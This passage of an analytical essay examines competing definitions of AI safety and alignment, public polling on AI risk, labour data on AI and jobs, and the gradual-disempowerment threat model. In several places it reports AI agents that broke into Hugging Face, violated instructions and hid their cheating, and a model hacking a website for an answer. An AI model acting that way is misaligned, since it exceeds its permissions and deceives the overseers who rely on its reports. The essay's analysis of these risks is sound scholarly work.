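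Their second reason is that the Safety Conception should reduce harm more effectively, because funders would rank every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Under the Catastrophic Conception, a researcher with a useful result about today's models would first have to argue that it will hold for future ones, and companies could talk about safety while resisting regulation of the harms they already cause.

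The second reason is weaker than the first because it compares a broad field that always ranks projects correctly with a narrow field that excludes some good ones, so the broad field is bound to look better. Real funders make mistakes, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that research on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A field that rewarded visible results might therefore neglect future disasters, even if they were the greater danger.

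They reply that work on catastrophes would no longer get priority automatically, but would still come first if it prevented the most harm, which they suspect it would not. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk would expect the opposite, since even a 10% chance of everyone dying amounts to 830 million expected deaths. So the choice between a broad field and a narrow one depends partly on how likely extinction is, which can't be determined from a definition.

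There are also reasons to define the field narrowly. David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. In his view, they were trying to make their work respectable by including problems such as self-driving cars that crash. The term then became so broad that some of them began to say "AI existential safety" instead. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses this name for preventing risks at least as morally serious as human extinction. A separate name lets specialists concentrate on one problem without implying that the others are unimportant, just as specializing in cancer doesn't imply that heart disease is unimportant. Preventing extinction may also need its own methods, because engineers usually learn from failures, which would be impossible after extinction.

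Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to a separate discipline, whatever it is called, because the smaller and larger harms are closely connected. But connected problems can still have separate specialists, as cancer and heart disease do.

Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues for the engineering approach, which would treat AI safety as the newest part of systems safety and base regulation on observable failures. The approach could cover many kinds of harm, because engineers can study a biased medical program as well as an exploding reactor. Its weakness, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, is that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of an autonomous agent that causes harm in pursuit of its own goals.

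*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) reserves "safety" for preventing unintended harm and uses "security" for protection against deliberate attacks. In its example, a message is sent with a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. The checksum reveals accidental errors, but an enemy who alters the text can calculate a new one. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, however, counts malicious use of AI under "safety". A system that is easy to misuse could therefore be safe in the paper's sense but not in the report's.

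The word "safe" still has meaning when people specify the harm they have in mind. A hygiene inspector might call a germ-free peanut sauce safe, while a doctor might call it dangerous because it could kill someone with an allergy. Both would be right, because they mean safe from different things. Researchers who disagree about which harms belong to their field can likewise agree that a system is safe from one harm and not from another.

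### Aligned with whom

In November 2026 Breakthrough Journal published an essay by two writers who have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental alarm, and who say they have no special knowledge of AI. They call the concept of misalignment "incoherent". People describe a model as misaligned when it follows instructions, for example to make a bioweapon, and also when it doesn't, for example when it hacks a website to find an answer it should have worked out. If both count as misalignment, the term seems to fit any behavior.

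The obvious reply is that these are two different failures with the same name. Helping with a bioweapon, like helping the poisoner, serves the user against the developer's wishes, while hacking the website goes against the wishes of both. Alignment is a relation between a system and a particular person or group, so the same behaviour can be aligned with one and misaligned with another without contradiction, just as a woman can be taller than her brother and shorter than her father.

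| What the model does | Matches the user's intentions? | Matches the developer's intentions? |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a user make a bioweapon | Yes | No |
| Refuses to help | No | Yes |
| Hacks a website for the answer | No | No |
| Works out the answer honestly | Yes | Yes |

Breakthrough Journal's own description of misalignment mentions both the people who "created" the models and those "using them". The essay also relies on the idea of misalignment with developers without using the word. It explains that the agents that broke into Hugging Face violated instructions and hid their cheating because training had rewarded tactics their developers did not intend.

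The reply answers the charge of incoherence, but calling both failures "misalignment" still causes trouble, because fixing one can make the other worse. Suppose a company's tests find 100 cases of hacking and 20 of help with weapons. After the company retrains the model to obey its users more closely, the tests find 10 cases of hacking and 50 of help with weapons. The company could truthfully announce that misalignment had fallen by half, from 120 cases to 60, although help with weapons had more than doubled. Many researchers avoid this problem by classifying help with bioweapons as misuse rather than misalignment.

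The essay's broader objection is that alignment presumes humans share a single will, and they do not. Even a rule against killing would be disputed, since armies are already building autonomous weapons to kill people.

The strength of this objection depends on whether alignment means matching intentions or matching values. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls these intent alignment and value alignment. Intent alignment does not require humanity to agree about anything. A weapon that attacks only the targets its commander chose is aligned with the commander, even if the people targeted object. The objection is much stronger against an AGI that acts for everyone according to "human values". If such a system set a country's hospital budget, it could not fully satisfy both the people who want to spend more on children and those who want to spend more on the old.

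Somebody therefore has to decide whose intentions or values count. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient in 2023, observed that the "we" in discussions of alignment was, for the time being, private companies. Stephen Casper, who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, told Liron Shapira in the interview *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a pause in AI development, but also wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about an AI that escapes its creators than about a handful of companies with extremely powerful AI, and better alignment could give those companies more power.

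Krueger shares part of this concern because an AI might be perfectly aligned with a company that cares about profit and not about people. He adds that nobody knows how aligned a system has to be, or how to verify that it is aligned enough. He writes that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems to the company to be aligned. Even a correct claim of alignment would therefore not establish who is at risk or how likely the harm is.

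### The aims behind the word

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the aims of the people who founded the field. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs common in Silicon Valley. These include transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves far beyond present human limits, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Torres was part of the movement built around these beliefs from 2009 to 2019.

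Torres's *AI Safety, Explained* (September 2026) calls the ultimate aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. By Torres's account, it meant any event that would prevent a future in which trillions of digital posthumans live across the universe. Yudkowsky and others then set out to ensure that superintelligence would not cause an existential catastrophe, which they called the alignment problem. Torres concludes that an "aligned" superintelligence is one that brings about the posthuman future. On this view, biological humans would die out in that future, so a superintelligence that was "safe" in the founders' sense would end the human species.

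Torres applies this only to the field "as traditionally conceived", so it need not cover researchers who joined with other aims. Torres (2026) also writes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that most of the movement wants posthumans to be transformed humans, and that many members reject AI simply replacing humanity. This is very different from the massacre that Coxon and Hubinger fear, but Torres still considers it extinction, and warned in *The Media Is Failing Us* that our biological species would almost certainly die out.

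The argument also depends on a change of definition. Torres first describes an existential risk as an event that would *prevent* the posthuman future, and later describes an existential catastrophe as any scenario in which that future *never happens*. Suppose a superintelligence cures most diseases and lets people decide what to do next, and they choose to stay human. Nothing has prevented the posthuman future, but it never happens, so this is a catastrophe only under the second definition. Torres needs that definition to show that a safe superintelligence must bring about a posthuman future. Toby Ord's account of existential risk does not require posthumans.

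At least one prominent figure, Soares, wants much more than most people would understand by "safe AI", which gives Torres some support. In an essay, Soares complained that "safety" names only part of his goal. He wants AI to produce the best possible long-term outcomes, and thinks humanity must eventually build superintelligence so that the resources of the universe go towards something wonderful. He fears that the word "safety" encourages people to settle for a harmless but useless system, or to refuse every risk. But he stated this larger aim openly and criticised the word for obscuring it, and he did not say in the essay that people should become posthuman.

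Many people who worry about AI have no such aim. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan argues that Torres treats several separate beliefs as one ideology, when many people worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders notice shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* similarly finds rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists among both the people who build AI and those who warn about it. Belonging to the same circles does not show that people want the same future.

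There are also clear individual exceptions. Krueger was a founding research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, and his fellow research director, Yarin Gal, called himself a safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Casper wants to halt work on aligning superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to reach utopia through aligned superintelligence.

It is harder to say how many researchers share the founders' aims. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of interviews with 17 specialists in 2024, records complaints that the movement had supported the leading AI companies and that it had called for an unhelpful pause. These complaints show some variety of opinion, but the interviewer chose people partly for their range of views, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, was available. The interviews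 therefore can't establish how much of the field fits Torres's description.

The origins of a field do not determine what its members want now. Chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, but chemists today are not trying to make gold. Torres's argument is a better reason to ask particular speakers what they hope an aligned AI will do than to assume they share the field's original goals.

### Stating the claim in full

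Much of the confusion comes from people who call a system safe and leave the rest of the claim unstated. A complete safety claim has four parts:

- which harm the speaker means
- how likely that harm is, at most
- to whom it could happen
- in what use of the system.

If H is the harm, G the group of people, U the use and ε the highest probability that the speaker is claiming, the claim has the form:

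P(H happens to someone in G | U) ≤ ε

For example, "this system is safe" might become "when a pharmacist uses this system to check a prescription, the chance that it recommends a fatal dose for the patient is at most one in a million". Someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction could accept this claim and still have that fear, because the claim only covers prescription checks.

The group matters because an average can hide a serious danger. Suppose the system recommends a wrong dose for 1% of all patients, but for 10% of patients from a minority that makes up 5% of the total. That minority would then receive half of the wrong recommendations. A researcher who studies bias and an engineer who studies medical errors would both want to know this, whichever definition of AI safety they prefer.

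How a model is used matters because the same model is more dangerous if it can operate drug pumps than if it only gives advice. A claim that an AGI is safe to deploy in general would have to cover uses nobody had thought of, so the evidence for it would be weaker.

Stating all four parts removes the disagreements that are only about words. The hygiene inspector and the doctor no longer seem to contradict each other about the peanut sauce. The bioweapon and the hacked website become separate risks, each with its own probability. But people can agree on what a claim means and still disagree about whether it is true. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million uses the words the same way Hubinger does, but disagrees about the probability.

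People can also agree on the probability and disagree about whether to accept it. The example of an imaginary AGI with a 2% chance of killing more than a billion people specified all four parts: the probability, the harm (death on that scale), the possible victims (anyone in the world) and the use (general deployment). The six standards still led to different conclusions about it. Calling a system safe describes its risk and also judges that risk acceptable, and the four parts supply only the description. They also don't determine how a funder should divide money between preventing biased medical software and preventing extinction.

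In a few cases, even how a person describes the harm depends on their values. Suppose a superintelligence offers to copy every human mind into a computer, after which the body dies, and everyone accepts. Some transhumanists would say nobody had died, while on Torres's view the human species would be extinct. They could agree on how likely this outcome is and that it would leave no living human bodies, and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

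## What the public means by AI danger and safety

Few people outside the field have had to choose between definitions of AI safety, but pollsters often ask the public whether AI is dangerous. Five American polls published between 16 September and 8 October 2026 found widespread worry about AI. They came out in the weeks after Coxon and Hubinger warned that AI could kill everyone. It's much harder to tell from these polls how many people expect a catastrophe, because the pollsters asked about different things.

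### Worry about human survival

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the result closest to the researchers' warning. It reports that 73% of American adults are concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The report puts those who are not so concerned or not concerned at all at 25%.

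The research firm Public First, polling for the news site Politico, asked Americans how great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that a further 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent. The two parties' voters differed less than their leaders do, with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters seeing at least a moderate risk.

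Other pollsters asked about less extreme harms. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though this was not the poll's most common worry. Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society", according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

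In a more recent Russian poll, the firm Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked whether fears that AI's further development may escape human control are justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 18% called them definitely justified, 41% "rather justified", and 31% exaggerated. Older Russians were the most worried, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among Americans under 30 than among those over 60.

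The dates and samples are listed below. Quinnipiac's come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 2.2 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | 3 |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | 3.5 |
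| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 2.9 |
| Russian Field/Naked Science | 3–6 November | 1,800 | 2.3 |

Public First began its poll five days after Coxon announced his resignation, so news coverage may have raised its figures. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But some opinions hardly changed. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a change small enough to be due to chance.

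Fear of extinction isn't new either. In a YouGov survey reported by the radio station WIOD (*Poll*, 2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

### How much depends on the wording

A person can be very concerned about something without thinking it likely. Parents may worry every morning that a car could hit their child on the way to school and still put the chance far below 1%. Quinnipiac's question includes the qualifiers "could" and "potentially", and a threat to human survival need not end in extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so bad.

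In 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about human extinction from any cause and, separately, how likely they thought it was. Among adults under 30, 62% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The two groups differed less on how likely they thought extinction was. Much of the younger group's extra concern therefore didn't come from thinking extinction was more likely.

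Public First's question is more about likelihood, and far fewer people chose its strongest answers. Only 17% thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain, and 37% chose either that or "significant". Those answers make up a majority only when combined with "moderate", which could mean a 2% chance to one person and 40% to another. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% has no obvious place on this scale. He might call it moderate because extinction probably won't happen, or significant because so many lives are at stake.

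The answers offered matter as much as the verb. In another 2023 survey, Quinnipiac asked people to choose between AI threatening humanity and AI helping it. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports that 54% chose the threat and 31% the help. Many people presumably thought AI might do both. The difference between this 54% and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 doesn't show that fear rose by 19 points, because the later question didn't offer help as an alternative.

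Support for stopping AI development also depends on which options a poll offers. Public First found that 48% wanted to pause because AI is already "good enough", while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. Some people who would choose a pause over continuing apparently prefer a slowdown to both, although the two polls also described the pause differently. CBS News reported in the headline on its poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

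There was a similar difference over competition with other countries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI "safely and responsibly", and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead. In the Public First poll, 43% would accept the United States falling behind if that made AI safer, while 37% would accept risks to keep the lead, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Safety led by 50 points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and by six in the Public First poll, where the question made clear what the country might have to give up.

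Headlines often lose these differences. Landymore's headline describes most Americans as "terrified", but people who call a risk moderate have not said how frightened they are. The Straits Times' full headline refers to AI companies failing to prevent "disaster", but the poll result refers to serious harm to society, which could include fraud, mass unemployment or faked election videos, as well as deaths. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that more than half believe AI "could wipe out humanity", which is accurate but weaker than it sounds, because it includes anyone who thinks there is even a small chance.

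### Jobs, misuse and survival compared

In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People rated each aim separately, so the poll shows that fears about jobs and human control are both common, but not which one people would put first.

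One of the people interviewed, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota named Ron Theusch, has both fears. He mainly worries that self-driving trucks will take his job, and he can picture them running on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody, and said he did not know where AI would end up. If a pollster asked Theusch whether AI was dangerous, his "yes" would not show that he had two very different dangers in mind.

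Fear for jobs in general is much more common than fear for one's own. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 70% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac surveyed by phone in mid-March expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Only 7% expected it to increase them. According to TechSpot, 30% of employed people in that poll worried that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. These figures measure expectations, not whether AI is reducing employment.

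Another common worry is that AI will harm politics. Chapman University in California surveys Americans each year about a long list of fears, and in April 2026 it asked specifically about AI for the first time. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9% of the 1,221 respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. That fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and American involvement in a new world war (58%). Harm to the economy from AI came seventh, at 49.7%, close to the 50.6% who feared losing someone they love. Third and seventh place are only about two points apart, so their order could easily be different in another sample. The survey took place five months before Coxon's posts.

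Quinnipiac's September poll asked people which worried them more, and 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. The public's greater fear is therefore closer to what researchers call misuse than to misalignment, the danger at the centre of Hubinger's warning. But those who chose humans may still fear the agents. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival from future AI, so at least a quarter of all adults must have had that concern without choosing autonomous agents as the greater worry.

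The two answers also overlap. If a criminal gang orders an AI agent to shut down a hospital, people are using AI to do harm, and the agent is carrying it out. A driver who loses his job to a self-driving truck might also say that people had used AI to harm him, although researchers generally wouldn't classify that as misuse.

### "Super Intelligence" as a government name for AI

On 29 September, President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean AI that far surpasses the best human minds.

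Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text of the order. Section 1 justifies the new name by the abilities of the most advanced systems, which it says increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". But Section 3 gives the term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set.

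A junk mail filter meets this definition because it predicts which messages its owner does not want. So does a program that recommends films. Both are now "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, though neither is even AGI. The definition covers nearly all AI systems, including many to which the reasons for the name do not apply.

In Section 3, Trump also gives his science and technology adviser 60 days to propose legislation that would define the term better, reflecting the abilities described in Section 1. On 28 November, the day of that deadline, Trump complained online that a Fox News presenter kept saying "artificial", and wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports his post and notes that the term has not caught on. The Straits Times' *Trump says US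 regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) adds that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process and might be challenged on free speech grounds under the First Amendment.

The order has limited legal effect because it does not change the wording of statutes or require changes to existing regulations or contracts. Its effect on public discussion could be larger. Someone who knows the word "superintelligence" only from government websites could think that Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence covers spam filters. The name of the government's new Super Intelligence Task Force also does not make clear whether the task force deals with future systems or all AI.

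Both newspapers describe the renaming as an attempt to improve AI's poor public image. If the name caught on, polls about "super intelligence" would be harder to interpret, because a person who called it safe might mean a chatbot, while another who called it dangerous might mean a machine that nobody could control.

### Where public and research usage differ

Researchers who study loss of control usually have escaped systems or permanent disempowerment in mind. The public seems to also mean more ordinary problems, which people can worry about without having thought about superintelligence. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 81% of respondents preferred to rely on AI and a human together to read medical scans, even if the AI alone had proved more accurate, while 3% would rely on the AI alone. In the same poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI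 program was their direct supervisor.

Most of those polled would keep a human involved even if that meant some loss of accuracy. They therefore object to removing the human, which is an early step towards gradual disempowerment, whether or not they have heard that it might lead there.

The public and researchers also rank the dangers differently. An older American survey summarised by AI Impacts found that people thought AI was likely to cause problems with privacy and cyberattacks, but did not see value alignment as a priority. The survey asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, and defined it as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The definition ensured that people answered the same question, but the answers don't show what they would have understood by the term without it. The results from autumn 2026 mostly refer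 to "AI", "future AI systems" or "advanced AI", and they don't establish what people understand by "AGI", "superintelligence" or "AI safety" either.

Public support for AI safety is strongest when the word "safety" is left vague. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Someone worried about chatbots giving children bad advice could agree with this, as could someone who expects extinction, but they would want different standards. The public is clearer about who should judge safety. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting the standards. A company's safety review of its own model, such as OpenAI's, would not meet this demand for independent oversight, however strict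 the review was.

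## Job loss and mass death as separate claims

The truck driver Ron Theusch has two worries about AI, which correspond to separate claims. One is that AI will do people's work well enough that employers stop paying people to do it. The other is that AI could kill people on a very large scale. These events would have different causes.

| | AI takes jobs | AI kills on a large scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Employers replace workers with cheaper systems that do as they are told | A system pursues a goal nobody intended, or someone uses it as a weapon |
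| Harm | Lost income, status and bargaining power | Death |
| Reversibility | Mostly reversible, through retraining, redistribution or new work | Irreversible for the dead, and for everyone in the case of extinction |
| Evidence | Payrolls, job adverts and surveys | Tests of existing systems, incidents, and arguments about future systems |
| Remedy | Income support, training, taxes on AI profits | Better alignment, monitoring, security, limits on capability |

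Losing a job can do lasting damage, especially at the start of a career, but a country that handles automation badly can try again with different taxes or laws. Economists can also measure job losses as they happen and correct their estimates a few months later. No AI system has yet caused a disaster that killed millions, so the evidence for the claim about mass death is less direct.

### Why neither claim implies the other

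Suppose an insurance company employs 1,000 people to handle claims. It buys an AI system that follows every instruction exactly, then dismisses 900 of those employees. The system is perfectly aligned with the company's intentions, and nobody dies. The company could replace so many people partly because the system follows instructions, since no insurer would trust its claims to a system that didn't.

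A disobedient AI system can be dangerous even if nobody loses their job to AI. An experimental model, for example, might try to break out of a laboratory without having replaced any workers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, American payroll records through June showed no general loss of jobs to AI. The break-in killed nobody, but it shows that AI agents can do serious unauthorised things without first taking over the economy.

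The two problems also need different remedies. A generous basic income would support the 900 claims handlers but would not stop an engineered virus. A perfectly reliable off switch might stop a rogue system, but it would not protect the handlers' jobs, because the insurance company would have no reason to use it.

The two outcomes can still be statistically connected, because both become more likely as AI becomes more capable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that someone builds AGI within a decade. With AGI, there is a 60% chance of mass unemployment and, independently, a 10% chance of mass death. Without it, the chances are 5% and zero. The overall chance of mass death is then 5%. But someone who learned only that mass unemployment had arrived should raise that estimate to about 9%. The job losses would not cause any of the deaths, but unemployment on that scale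 would be strong evidence that AGI existed.

### What the labour data show

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using existing ratings of how far a language model could automate each occupation's tasks.

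They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%.

Workers aged 22 to 25 fared much worse. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a gap of 19%, because employment at 89% of its 2022 level is 19% lower than employment at 110%. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed jobs showed no comparable gap.

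Most of this came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them instead of helping them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment of young workers grew by about 10 percentage points less in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for automation. A general hiring slump would not obviously produce that pattern, so it is some of their best evidence that AI is involved.

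They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. They tend to need more education, for example, and to be easier to do from home. One way to check is to compare the most and least exposed fifths after adjusting for such differences. For workers aged 22 to 25 the results, from a panel of firms that goes back to 2018, were:

| Adjusted for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed (percentage points) |
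|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Working from home | −15 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments it is small enough that it could be due to chance. It's unclear whether the education adjustment removes a false effect, because the pandemic damaged the education of young graduates, or part of the real one, because AI is good at exactly what universities teach.

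National data also give the finding less support. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's result was also compatible with no gap. ADP's customers are larger than typical American firms, so the fall in hiring may be less severe elsewhere.

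Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains much of what other economists have blamed on AI. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder when everyone is at home, so an employer with remote staff has a reason to prefer experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. The rankings of occupations by remote work and by AI exposure score 0.77 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

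To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. They compared how hiring changed in occupations with more and less exposure to each. Considered alone, high exposure to either one predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found less junior hiring at firms that had adopted remote work, which makes it less likely that the result comes from how exposure was rated.

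The timing gives their explanation some support. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that exposed jobs were losing ground before the release, but they attribute this to the end of a pandemic boom. By November 2022 those jobs had roughly returned to their earlier position relative to others, and they kept falling for more than three years afterwards.

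Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The gap appears even in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams therefore disagree partly because their data differ, and neither can resolve that by adding another adjustment. The gap grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months, which fits a rapidly improving technology better than a change in office habits that happened in 2020, although employers may take years to adapt to remote work.

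Studies mostly suggest that AI is not causing the weak job market for recent graduates. OPB describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis that found AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. Because graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, the institute doubts that AI is driving the weakness.

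That last inference is reasonable for the labour market as a whole, but a general slowdown could hide a smaller effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed.

AI may well have kept some young people from getting a first job, but nobody has reliably separated its effect from that of remote work. The evidence of mass unemployment is much weaker still. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. They stress that their own results concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and do not rule out large effects of AI on work.

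### How job loss could lead to a loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that replacing human workers with AI could eventually lead humanity to lose control of its future, and perhaps to go extinct, even if no AI system rebels. If so, the obedient system at the insurance company is part of an existential risk. Today's labour market is still far from the one the paper describes.

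Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments and markets treat people fairly well partly because they depend on them. People can influence an institution deliberately, by voting, going on strike or shopping elsewhere, but they also influence it simply by being necessary. A government that starves its farmers will soon have no food, and one that mistreats its soldiers may not survive. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

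The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. Firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that don't.
2. Wages shrink. About 60% of American national income now goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. As people earn less, companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from workers, so they gain less from keeping the population educated, healthy and content.
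4. AI systems replace officials, police and soldiers. A ruler no longer depends on human beings who might refuse an order.
5. Strikes and protests lose their force. Elections may continue, but the officials people elect depend on AI systems to write the laws, explain them and carry them out.

Oil states are the closest precedent for the third step. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. Such governments need less tax from their citizens and often give them less say. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect, except that an oil state still needs people to staff its army.

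They make a related argument about culture. Ideologies that destroyed their followers have usually died out with them, which has limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an ideology no matter how few people survived to believe it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy for job loss, taxing AI companies to pay everybody an income, could make the political problem worse. Citizens would rely on payments from a government that no longer depended on them for money. If the government later cut the payments, people without jobs could not pressure it by threatening to stop working.

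They distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, and may even become richer, but have little influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to stay alive. AI-run companies might outbid people for land and energy, for example. If a family's income doubled while the price of food and heating quadrupled, it could afford only half as much of them. Extinction could follow if this went far enough and people had no political power left to stop it.

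Each AI system could be doing what its owner asked throughout. The insurance company wants its claims handled cheaply, the army wants accurate drones, and the tax office wants fewer errors. Aligning each system with its owner would therefore not solve the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They suggest partial measures, such as tracking how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human approval for some of them, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. A country that adopted these on its own might fall behind its rivals, so they think the measures would need international agreement.

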